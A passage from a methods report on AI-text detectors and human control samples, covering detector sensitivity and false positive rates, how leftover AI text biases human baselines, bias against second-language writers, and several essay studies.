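| Imitation of an author (297) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitation of a scientist (99 of those) | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss because a model had written all of every passage. Someone assembling a control group would also drop mixed texts, and if those no longer count as misses, the miss rate on imitations falls to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. All three detectors did worst on scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists but only one of its 33 imitations of fiction writers.

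### Genres and formats that detectors handle badly

AI-written mathematics is even harder to detect. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on AI-written proofs extracted from PDF files. Using its own labels, the detector caught only 32% of them. With a threshold set to flag 0.1% of human passages, it caught 66%.

Detector companies choose thresholds that almost never flag human writing, because a false accusation can seriously harm a student. Researchers screening text can tolerate more false alarms, since discarding a human essay accuses nobody. Jabarian and Imas recommend a lower threshold wherever missing an AI text does more harm than a false alarm, which is usually true for a control group. If the detector returns a score as well as a label, the researcher can choose the threshold, ideally by testing it on old text of the same genre.

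The file format can also cause errors. Masrour and colleagues advise users to remove headers and footers before submitting a document, and to use plain text or Word files because extraction from PDF can introduce stray characters.

Pangram 4 is still weak in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 71% on non-English AI texts, about twice that of Open Pangram, the free version. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A researcher applying a strict rule that excludes AI translations therefore can't count on this detector to find them.

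### New models and deliberate rewriting

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Ren and colleagues had it write scientific abstracts and ran them through Pangram, a detector that had been near-perfect on text from older models. Pangram labelled only 34% of the abstracts as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The detection rate rose significantly after Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May, and Pangram's notes for version 3.3 list better detection of GPT-5.4 and later models among the changes.

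At the time, Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues don't know why their result was so different, but suggest that their texts may have been shorter or their prompt unlike those in Pangram's training data. Either explanation would worry a researcher, because the texts they screen will also vary in length and come from unknown prompts.

The update came about ten weeks after GPT-5.4's release. Claude Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5, so a detector with a ten-week delay would nearly always be behind at least one major model. The delay affects general models too, because they can't have learned the habits of a model released after their own training.

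The miss rate can also vary between kinds of text within a collection. When Nakajima and Mizuno had a series of models rewrite abstracts, Pangram missed 45% of the rewrites in the health sciences, 33% in the life sciences, 31% in the physical sciences and 27% in the social sciences. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human. These averages include the new models on which Pangram did worst, so they don't represent every model.

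Detectors can miss AI text that someone has deliberately rewritten to evade them. When Ren and colleagues rewrote AI abstracts this way while keeping their content, Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. They counted an "AI-assisted" label as half a detection, so dropping assisted texts as well would remove somewhat more than 27%. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to StealthGPT, a commercial tool that disguises AI text, but that result may not hold for other tools.

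A detector could still distinguish the rewritten abstracts from human ones. It caught 93% of them when it used the whole unlabelled batch, which let it adjust to what the rewritten texts had in common. A researcher with a complete collection could in principle do the same. However, this version of the method also learns from text known to be human, and it assumes that the human texts in the batch are of the same kind. If the known human text is from 2021 and the batch is from 2026, drift would break that assumption. The alternative described earlier, which learns from known AI text instead, handles drift but misses more AI writing.

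The amount of recent text disguised in this way is unknown. The practice is probably rare on shop pages, whose owners have little reason to evade detectors, and more common in student essays and paid writing tasks, which someone may check. These last two are also the genres researchers most often want.

To reduce the errors that new models cause, a researcher can keep the original texts, record the detector's version and the run date, and screen again after the detector is next updated. Leaving out the most recent few months of text also helps, because developers will have had more time to update the detector for the models in use when the remaining text was written.

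### How much AI text remains after screening

The AI share that remains depends on the prevalence *p* before screening, the detector's sensitivity *s* and its false positive rate *f*. The screened set contains the AI texts that the detector missed, *p* × (1 − *s*), and the human texts that it passed, (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*). So

AI share left = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If 35% of 10,000 recent English texts are AI-generated, in line with the estimates for new web pages, the sample contains 3,500 AI texts and 6,500 human ones. If the detector flags almost no human text, the results for three of the sensitivities reported so far are as follows.

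| Sensitivity | Source of the figure | AI texts missed | AI share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Pangram 4.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon, fully AI text | 105 | 1.6% |
| 72% | Open Pangram, standard test texts | 980 | 13% |
| 27% | Pangram, deliberately rewritten abstracts | 2,555 | 28% |

Screening with a detector that has 97% sensitivity reduces the AI share from 35% to 1.6%, which can still be too much for calibrating another detector. With 27% sensitivity, the share falls only to 28%, yet the researcher may believe that the set is clean. Getting the share below 1% would require a sensitivity of at least 98.1%, and getting it below 0.1% would require at least 99.8%.

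If a detector misses a larger share of AI text in one field than in another, more AI text can remain in that field after screening. With Nakajima and Mizuno's miss rates, if 35% of the abstracts in every field were AI text, AI text would make up 20% of the screened health abstracts and 12% of the screened social science abstracts. A study comparing human writing in the two fields could mistake the effect of this leftover AI text for a difference in how health researchers and social scientists write.

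The 97% also applies only to text that a model wrote in full. When a person had the ideas and a model wrote or reworded the prose, the best general models in Desai and colleagues' study caught about 80% of the texts. Suppose that 2,500 of the 3,500 AI texts are fully AI-written and 1,000 are reworded human drafts. The detector would then miss 75 fully AI-written texts and 200 reworded drafts, so 4.1% of the screened set would break a strict rule, mostly because of AI editing.

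Starting with text that contains less AI writing helps as much as using a better detector. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 5.8% of .gov pages contain AI text. If Open Pangram also detects 72% of these pages, screening with it would reduce the share to 1.7%, about the same as the best detectors achieve on ordinary new pages. However, the sample would contain only government writing.

A second detector helps only if it catches AI texts that the first one misses. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed. At that rate, 353 of the 980 AI texts left by Open Pangram would remain after the second screening, making up 5% of the final collection. If the two detectors' errors were independent, a second detector with a sensitivity of 97% would leave only about 29, or under 0.5%. A general model may catch more of the texts Pangram misses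 than another version of Pangram would, because it works differently, but this needs testing on the same AI texts.

A detector's sensitivity is most useful when researchers measure it themselves. They need a few hundred old human texts of the right genre and several current models to write mirrors of them, in the same format and length as the real collection. If the detector catches 194 of 200 mirrors, its sensitivity is 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99%. If 35% of the real collection is AI-written, the AI share left after screening would be between 0.7% and 3.3%. This range is optimistic if the people who wrote the real texts used other models, edited the output or disguised it.

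### Testing detectors on screened text

A collection screened with a detector is useless as a human set for testing that same detector. The researcher has already removed every text that the detector flags, so its false positive rate on the collection will be zero.

Testing a different detector is more misleading, because the result looks informative. After screening at 97% sensitivity, the set in the table has 6,605 texts, of which 105 are AI-written. A perfect detector would flag those 105, and the researcher would report a false positive rate of 1.6%. A worse detector that missed all 105 would appear to make no mistakes. The test measures how often a detector agrees with the screening detector, not how often it is correct.

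Desai and colleagues' study had only Pangram's labels for its recent news articles. The general models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labelled human as AI-written. Without other labels, it is unclear whether the model that flagged the most articles was the most error-prone or the best at recognising AI writing that Pangram misses.

Checking whether a detector is right takes evidence that doesn't come from a detector, such as a page's date. In a check by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Pangram 4 flagged none of those 1,593, and the age of the pages makes it very likely that Pangram 4 was right. If the pages had been from 2026, their date wouldn't have helped show which detector was right.

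Desai and colleagues' work on identifying authors offers an indirect check for signed text. They asked models to name the writers of 1,559 recent public peer reviews. Pangram had flagged 770 of the reviews, and the models named the reviewer in only 1% to 4% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 28% of the rest. The rates would have been about the same if Pangram had flagged reviews at random, so the flags clearly track a real difference between the reviews. That difference need not always be AI use, because a bland review by a person would also be hard to attribute. A correct name also doesn't prove that the reviewer wrote without AI help, since a model's rewording often leaves the reviewer's specialist knowledge in place.

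### The human texts that screening removes

Screening also discards some human texts, the ones that look most like AI writing. Pangram 4 should discard very few human texts if they are ordinary English prose. Open Pangram would discard about 290 of the 6,500 human texts if its false positive rate matched the 4.5% found on older English web pages.

Losing 290 texts at random would hardly matter. But if the discarded texts use "crucial" more often than the others, the screened set will understate how often people use the word. The detector will have removed part of the overlap between human and AI writing that the study was supposed to measure.

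Lowering the threshold makes this worse, because the detector catches more AI texts but also discards more human ones. That may be acceptable in a study of reading speed or factual errors, but a researcher studying style would do better to keep the threshold high and accept more contamination, whose effect can at least be estimated.

The AI texts that remain bias the result in the opposite direction, by making the human set look more like AI writing. The detector probably missed them because they have fewer of the usual signs, so they affect the result less than the same number of typical AI texts would. Which of the two errors is larger depends on the word or habit being measured.

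Screening will also remove more of some people's writing than others'. Masrour and colleagues list bullet points, instructions, technical manuals, templated text and dense equations as more prone to false alarms. A detector could also wrongly flag people who have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary, even if they write every word themselves. A control group without them would represent only people who don't sound like a chatbot.

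## Measuring a detector's false positive rate

The screening calculations took the detector's false positive rate as given. Measuring it requires running the detector on texts that people certainly wrote and counting the flags. This measurement depends on certified human text more than any other in the field. Sensitivity is easier to measure, because researchers can have models write as many test texts as they need, and a few wrong labels do little harm. If 1% of an AI test set were really human-written, a detector that catches 95% of AI text would seem to catch 94%. The same share of wrong labels in a human test set can make a very good detector's false positive rate look ten times as high as it is.

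### How contamination inflates the measured rate

Take a set of supposedly human texts in which a share *c* is contamination. The detector flags the human texts at its true false positive rate, *f*, and the AI texts at its sensitivity, *s*. The human texts make up 1 − *c* of the set, so

measured rate = (1 − *c*)*f* + *cs*

This is the equation used for the prevalence correction, with contamination in place of prevalence. Suppose a detector has a true false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 95%, and a researcher runs it on 100,000 texts.

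| Contamination | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 99 | 950 | 1.05% |
| 5% | 95 | 4,750 | 4.8% |

If one in a thousand of the supposedly human texts is AI-written, the measured false positive rate nearly doubles. At 5% contamination, 98% of the flags are correct, but the researcher counts them all as false positives.

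Contamination inflates the measured false positive rate most for good detectors. At 5% contamination, a poor detector with the same true false positive rate but a sensitivity of only 30% would have a measured rate of 1.6%. In a benchmark built on that set, the poor detector's false positive rate would appear to be a third of the good one's.

A researcher who knows the contamination can solve the equation for *f*, but small errors in the contamination estimate change the answer too much for this to be practical. With a measured rate of 1.05%, assuming 1% contamination gives the correct answer of 0.1%, assuming 0.9% gives about 0.2%, and assuming 1.1% gives practically zero. Nobody can estimate a set's contamination that precisely without checking where the texts came from, and after checking, it would be simpler to remove the bad ones.

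If a detector flags AI text more often than human text, any AI text in a supposedly human set can only raise the measured false positive rate. A low rate is therefore good evidence that the detector rarely flags human text, even if a few of the texts are doubtful, unless someone has already screened the set with a detector. A high rate could come from a poor detector or from AI text in the set.

As the earlier example of the calibration abstracts showed, contamination does more damage when the researcher uses the set to choose a threshold. In general,

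highest possible sensitivity = target rate / contamination

whenever the contamination is larger than the target. If the threshold flags 1% of a set with 5% contamination, it can catch at most a fifth of the AI texts, so the detector's sensitivity to AI text of that kind can't exceed 20%. Stricter targets need cleaner sets. With a target of 0.01%, which is about what the leading companies report, contamination of 0.1% would cap sensitivity at 10%. The cap applies only to AI text that scores like the contamination, and the detector would still catch AI text with higher scores.

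If the set covers several years, sorting the flagged texts by date is an easy check. Human writing flagged by mistake should appear in every year, while chatbot text will be concentrated after November 2022.

### How many texts it takes

Even a perfectly clean set can show only so much. If a detector's true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* human texts is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a run without mistakes, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

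*n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the true rate were any higher than this, the detector would have made at least one mistake 95% of the time.

| Human texts, none flagged | A set of this size | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | The AITDNA texts written without AI | 3% |
| 200 | The human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* | 1.5% |
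| 9,687 | The trusted English documents of Desai and colleagues | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | – | 0.01% |

In *Synthetic Sources?*, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts from a standard benchmark. The paper describes this as roughly consistent with the false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 that the two companies report, but the result is also consistent with a rate 150 times as high.

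The set that Desai and colleagues used is large enough to show that some detectors are worse than others, but not to rank the best ones. Pangram 4.1 flagged nothing. Gemini 4 Carbon's single flag raises its upper limit from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, or 0.05%, so the two could easily have the same true rate. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged about ten (0.10%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged about 208 (2.15%), which is clearly worse.

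Researchers can also use a clean human set to compare detectors fairly, by setting their thresholds to give the same false positive rate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 82.7% of the AI-written or AI-edited texts at its normal threshold, but only 62.0% when Desai and colleagues held its false positive rate to 1%. Opus 5.5 could use a lower threshold at that rate, and the share it caught rose from 93.0% to 96.1%.

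For a general-purpose model, the false positive rate also depends on the prompt. In a test on about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly attributed the ideas in 22.9% of human texts to AI when the prompt was a bare question. With the final prompt, which defined the terms and asked for evidence before the verdict, the rate was 2.2%. The rate at which it wrongly attributed the prose to AI stayed just above 3% with all the prompts. Anyone who relies on a published rate for such a model should use the exact prompt it was measured with.

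The 3/*n* rule assumes that the texts are independent. If something in a website's template sets off the detector, 300 pages from that site provide little more evidence than one page. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives on the web cluster by site, probably for this reason. A sample of 10,000 pages from 50 sites provides much less evidence than 10,000 independent pages would, so it is better to take a page or two from as many sites as possible.

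### Old web pages as a negative control

A negative control is a group in which the effect under study can't occur, so anything the instrument finds there must be a mistake. Visokay and colleagues used 30 Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as a negative control. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of standard human texts, then ran the detectors on the old web pages and counted nearly every flag as an error.

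| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most-linked sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Both detectors made several times as many mistakes on English web pages as on the standard texts, and Open Pangram did far worse on pages that mix English with another language. The language label covers everything on the page, so some of these "bilingual" pages may be ordinary English articles with a foreign-language menu or footer.

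The table also shows that which detector is safer depends on page length. Binoculars made almost twice as many mistakes as Open Pangram on short pages, but less than a quarter as many on long ones. An average over all lengths or all websites would mislead someone who collects only product descriptions.

A researcher can copy this method on a small scale. For a study of recipe sites, they can run the detector on a few thousand archived recipe pages from before 2022, with the text extracted by the same software. This will give a much more relevant false positive rate than any benchmark. They can use half of the pages to set the threshold and the other half to check it.

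The method assumes that the old pages contain practically no AI text. If some do, the measured rate is too high. Visokay and colleagues tested this assumption by running Pangram 4 on 670 random pages from each of the 30 crawls, using at most the first 750 words of each page. Pangram 4 flagged two of the 20,100 pages, and Open Pangram had flagged neither. If both flags were mistakes, Pangram 4's false positive rate on these pages was about 0.01%, with an upper limit of about 0.03%. If either page did contain AI text, the rate was lower.

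Another check is to count the pages that two unrelated detectors both flag. Detectors that err for different reasons should rarely flag the same human page by mistake, but they should tend to flag the same AI pages. Among 1.77 million old pages with English text, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected by chance. On a standard benchmark, both detectors flagged 58% of AI texts. If even 0.1% of the old pages had been AI text of that kind, both detectors should have flagged about 1,000 more pages.

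This second check is weaker evidence than the Pangram 4 result, however. The researchers' statistical model suggests that Binoculars hardly distinguishes AI from human text on real web pages, despite doing well on the benchmark. If so, it would have missed most AI pages, and the two detectors would rarely have flagged the same ones.

A negative control can't measure a detector's false positive rate on current human writing. The newest control pages are five years old, and Ren and colleagues' simulation showed that an unchanged detector can make more mistakes as people's writing style changes.

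### Flags on recent text

A false positive rate is hard to measure on recent text because nobody knows which flags are mistakes. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from four fields. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so both false positive rates on such text are probably below 1%. A baseline that relied on the small model GPT-5 Nano flagged 46.7% of the same 306 abstracts.

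Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025 (about 50), and GPTZero flagged 8.9% (about 30). Karr and colleagues call these figures "flag rates" because some authors may have used AI. But they also set them beside the companies' claims of false positive rates below 1%, which aren't comparable and may lead readers to mistake the flags for errors.

| Field | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
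|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 0% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 0% | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 0% | 26.6% | 15.2% |

The differences between fields could reflect detector errors, but the style of political science and theology can't fully explain them, because neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in those fields. In the ten years between the two sets of abstracts, either authors began to use AI or human style drifted. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher AI scores, which could put theologians at a disadvantage. But that analysis mixed original abstracts with AI rewrites, so it can't show what happens on human writing alone.

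AI use seems the more likely cause of most of the flags. Karr and colleagues also had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, improve the prose of every abstract. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 37.6%. If these figures are the detectors' sensitivities and neither flags human text, then Pangram's flags imply that 0.149 / 0.644 = 23% of the recent abstracts contain AI text, and GPTZero's imply 0.089 / 0.376 = 24%. The two estimates are close even though the sensitivities are very different, as they should be if about a quarter of the authors had a model polish their abstract.

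That agreement isn't proof. If models had written the flagged abstracts from scratch, the relevant sensitivities would be about 97% and 84%, and the two estimates would be 15% and 11%. The detectors' mistakes on human text could also occur in the same ratio by chance. The measured rate depends on both the false positive rate and the contamination, so analyzing these abstracts alone can't separate the two with certainty.

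The same ambiguity affects the 812 news articles from November 2026 that Pangram had labelled human. Every model that Desai and colleagues tested on these articles flagged a much larger share of them than of the trusted set. Results for three of these models are shown here.

| Model | Trusted English documents flagged | Recent "human" news flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 0.5% |
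| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 20.6% |

Contamination alone can't explain these figures. The three models caught 75% to 78% of the articles that Pangram labelled AI. If they caught a similar share of any AI articles that Pangram missed, and had the same false positive rates as on the trusted set, Gemini's flags would imply contamination of 0.6%, Claude's 4.3% and DeepSeek's 25%. All three were given the same articles, so at least two of them must have had a higher false positive rate on this news, or a different sensitivity, than the calculation assumes. Most of DeepSeek's 167 flags were probably false positives, because none of the other models flagged more than 5% of the articles.

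Supervised writing sessions would show a detector's true false positive rate on current writing. At the earlier estimate of about $26 per usable text, collecting the 300 texts needed to show that the rate is below 1% would cost roughly $7,800. Showing that it is below 0.1% would cost about $78,000, and below 0.01% about $780,000, even if the detector made no mistakes. A more realistic plan is to measure the rate on thousands of old texts, then use a few hundred supervised ones to check that it hasn't risen sharply. If the rate had risen to 5%, the detector would flag about 15 of 300 texts.

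### Errors on second-language writers

A detector with a low average false positive rate can still have a high rate for one group of people. In the best-known example, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reported that detectors were more likely to flag English text by non-native speakers, including essays for the TOEFL, an English test. The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition, which can make their text resemble a model's.

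That result applies to the detectors of 2023, and it compares different people, who may have written about different things. *Style as a Confound* avoids the second problem by comparing papers before and after editing. It used 135,389 texts that non-native speakers had submitted to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the authors works. The study counted every flag on a document from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive. It tested 13 publicly available detectors, six of which appear here.

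| Detector | False positives before editing | False positives after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Professional editing halved MAGE's false positive rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's, so the effect of more polished English evidently depends on the detector. If non-native English were what triggered these detectors, editing should have lowered the rate for all of them.

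The range of false positive rates, from 0% to 100%, is weaker evidence of bias than it seems because the study has no texts by native speakers for comparison. A detector that flags every document would presumably flag theirs too. The researchers used each detector's default threshold and didn't adjust it for academic prose, so the worst figures may mainly reflect bad thresholds. Thresholds may also partly explain why Binoculars made almost no mistakes here but flagged 3% of old English web pages. The study didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, so it provides little evidence about the detectors that researchers would now choose.

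The data of Desai and colleagues include some reassuring evidence about Pangram. Their human documents include 657 essays by English learners. The exclusions were aimed at other kinds of text, so all or nearly all of these essays were probably among the 9,687 documents that they trusted. Pangram flagged none of those documents, so its false positive rate on such essays would be below about 0.5%. However, the essays have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained their detectors on them.

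An average false positive rate can't replace this breakdown because it can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a test set has 9,500 texts by native speakers, of which a detector flags 0.01%, and 500 by second-language writers, of which it flags 2%. The detector would flag about 11 of the 10,000 texts, an excellent overall rate of 0.11%, but it would be 200 times as likely to flag a text by a second-language writer as one by a native speaker. If a researcher used it to screen a control group, nearly all the human texts it removed would be by second-language writers.

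The 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately. Showing that the rate for second-language writers is below 0.1% requires 3,000 of their texts with none flagged, no matter how many texts by native speakers are in the set.

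## Comparing AI with people when the human sample is impure

A human sample may contain some AI text even after dating and screening. Researchers can still make the comparison if they work out how much this contamination could have changed the result. Contamination usually makes AI and human writing look more alike than they are, but it can also create false differences between groups of people.

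### How contamination shrinks a difference

Suppose that AI texts average *A* on some measure and human texts average *H*. If a share *c* of the human sample is AI text of the same kind as the comparison text, the sample averages (1 − *c*)*H* + *cA*. Subtracting this from *A* gives

observed difference = (1 − *c*) × (*A* − *H*)

If AI wrote 24% of the texts in the human sample, roughly Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages in all languages, a true difference of 0.40 standard deviations will measure as about 0.30. The number of texts needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the study needs (1 / 0.76)² = 1.7 times as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 170 texts per group instead of 100.

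This kind of contamination can't create or reverse a difference between AI and human texts. If a study finds a difference, the true difference is at least as large. A finding of no difference is weaker evidence, because AI text in the human sample may have hidden a real one.

This reasoning fails if the AI text in the human sample came from a different model. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that make sentences hard to read, such as long strings of nouns. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. Suppose people use 10 such features per 1,000 words, Opus 5.5 uses 12 and Opus 5 uses 20. If Opus 5 wrote 24% of the human sample, the sample would average 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 = 12.4. Opus 5.5's writing would then seem easier to read than people's, although it is harder.

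### False differences between groups

Contamination does more harm when a study compares groups of people who use AI at different rates. If AI text scores 0.5 higher than human text on some trait, then

false difference = 0.5 × (AI share in one group − AI share in the other)

With AI shares of 40% and 10%, the groups appear to differ by 0.15 even if their own writing is identical. Screening with a detector that catches 72% of AI text and flags no human text would reduce the AI shares to about 16% and 3%, and the false difference to 0.06. If the detector caught 97% of AI text, the false difference would be less than 0.01.

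University applications are a real example of unequal AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme prohibited AI, but in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones.

Those figures count applicants, and most of those flagged had probably written some of their essays themselves. In the two previous cycles, flagged applicants submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays out of about five. If the same was true of both groups in 2025, AI wrote about 32% of the international applicants' essays and 18% of the domestic applicants'. With an AI effect of 0.5, that would create a false difference of 0.07.

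The essays' scores for grammar, style and clarity also rose about twice as much for international applicants between the years before ChatGPT and 2025. Comparing the two groups' English using the 2025 essays would therefore give a different result than using the 2021 essays, even if neither group's unaided writing had changed.

The formula can also test whether AI use could explain a published group difference. If two groups differ by 0.15 and AI text scores 0.5 higher than human text, the groups' shares of AI text would have to differ by 0.15 / 0.5 = 30 percentage points to explain all of it. A researcher who can rule out a gap that large can conclude that at least part of the difference is real.

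### Bounds on the human rate

Often a researcher has an estimate of the contamination but doesn't know which texts are AI-written or what they are like. It is still possible to calculate a range for the human rate. Suppose that 30% of the texts in a sample have some feature, such as a rhetorical question, and that 20% of the sample is AI text. If *a* is the unknown share of those AI texts with the feature, then

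human rate = (0.30 − 0.20 × *a*) / 0.80

If every AI text has the feature, the human rate is 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%. If none does, it is 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%. Apart from sampling error, the true human rate must lie between these two values.

| Contamination | Example | Range for the human rate if 30% of the sample has the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | New English text after screening at 97% sensitivity | 28.9% to 30.5% |
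| 5% | – | 26.3% to 31.6% |
| 20% | – | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 33% | Unscreened English web pages | 0% to 44.8% |

At 33% contamination, the range is almost useless because the AI texts alone could account for every case of the feature, which would make the human rate zero.

Knowing roughly how often AI texts use a feature narrows the range a lot. If current models use rhetorical questions in 40% to 60% of comparable texts, then at 20% contamination the human rate is between 22.5% and 27.5%. If the contamination could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the range widens to between 17% and 29%. After screening, the researcher should estimate *a* only from AI test texts that the detector missed, because the AI texts left in the sample also escaped it.

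These ranges require a measure with a minimum and a maximum, such as the share of texts that contain a word, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. The word's average frequency doesn't work because a few AI texts could use the word hundreds of times and raise the average by almost any amount.

### Control groups in four essay studies

Isley and colleagues used their applications in two ways, and the two control groups differed greatly in quality. They measured how AI changed the essays by comparing application cycles before and after ChatGPT's release. The last deadline in the earlier group was 1 December 2022, one day after the release, so practically all those essays contain no chatbot text. Essay quality rose sharply in the later cycles, mostly in grammar, style and clarity.

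This comparison has other weaknesses. Scores for leadership and commitment to public service had started to rise before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of their increase. The essays were graded by a language model, and such models often prefer AI prose. The researchers weighted its grades to match ratings by admissions officers, which should reduce that bias. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.70.

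To measure how AI use affected admission, the researchers compared applicants from 2023 and 2024 by the number of their essays that GPTZero flagged. Each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for about 400 details of the applications. The control group was the applicants with no flagged essays, and the researchers concede that some of them used AI undetected. GPTZero missed most of the AI-polished abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test, so the control group may include many AI-polished essays.

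If a third of the unflagged essays were AI-written and carried the same penalty, the true penalty would be 1.5 / 0.67, or about 2.3 points. But admissions officers may also have failed to notice the AI writing that GPTZero missed. The study can therefore support a claim about detectable AI writing, as Isley and colleagues say, but not about all AI use.

Uncertain labels also limit an experiment in which five officers judged whether 100 essays were AI-written. Their AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But all the essays were from 2023 or 2024 and were labeled only by a detector, so the experiment measured how well the officers agreed with the detector. If the 50 human essays had come from the earlier cycles instead, half the labels would have been nearly certain.

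Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, avoided this problem by using only essays from people who applied in 2022 or earlier. They measured how far each essay's ideas were from the common clusters of ideas, and compared 1,600 student essays with 1,000 by GPT-5 mini on the same questions. The students' essays scored about one standard deviation higher on this measure. Students whose ideas were rarest in the AI essays tended to write more creatively and had slightly better grades at university.

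This control group is strong evidence of how students wrote before ChatGPT. It can't show whether applicants in 2026 still have more varied ideas than a model, and it includes only students who enrolled at one of three American institutions.

The same study compared unusual uses for a fork listed by 193 people without AI and 100 people using GPT-4. The unaided group scored 0.385 higher. Its answers date from 2022 and 2023, so a few could have come from ChatGPT. If 10% of that group had used AI in the same way as the GPT-4 group, the true difference would be about 0.43.

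The origin of the human text is less clear in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, for which Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) took 1,375 essays labelled human from a public dataset and had a model improve each in three ways. The variance in how the essays connected their ideas fell by 70% to 78%. The metadata listed in the paper describe the essays' length, but not when or how students wrote them, so the control group is only as reliable as the dataset's labels.

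In a study of variety, contamination doesn't always shrink the result. A human sample with some AI text has a variance of

(1 − *c*) × human variance + *c* × AI variance + *c*(1 − *c*) × (difference in averages)²

Suppose the human variance is 1 and the AI variance is 0.25, so the true loss of variety is 75%. If 10% of the human sample is AI text and the human and AI averages differ by 2, the sample's variance is 0.9 + 0.025 + 0.36 = 1.285. The apparent loss is then 81%, because the AI texts form a separate cluster that makes people look more varied. If the averages differ by only 0.5, the apparent loss is 74%.

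Clark and colleagues compared AI essays with 2,934 highly graded student essays from PERSUADE 2.0, the collection of American school essays described earlier. For chatbot conversations and coding sessions, they had to use film subtitles and posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, as the human text. All nine leading models they tested used more rare word pairs than people did. In the chat comparison, genre is a bigger worry than contamination, because people in films don't talk as they would to an assistant.

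They also used a control that needs no human text. They used software to translate the AI text into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording, and checked which features became rarer. Translation software favours common phrases, so rare word pairs might have disappeared from any text. But the effect was small or absent for several older or less heavily trained models, which suggests that translation alone didn't cause it. This method can show that a more ordinary wording was available, but not how often people would have chosen it.

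### AI judges that prefer AI text

Studies of whether AI judges prefer AI text depend on two human samples, one to write texts and one to judge them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, papers and films based on pairs of descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a model. The results for GPT-4's descriptions are below.

| Item | AI judges choosing the AI description | People choosing the AI description | Source of the human descriptions |
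|---|---|---|---|
| 109 products | 89% | 36% | Listings on a shopping site |
| 100 papers | 78% | 61% | Abstracts from a 2019 collection |
| 250 films | 70% | 58% | Wikipedia summaries from a 2013 collection |

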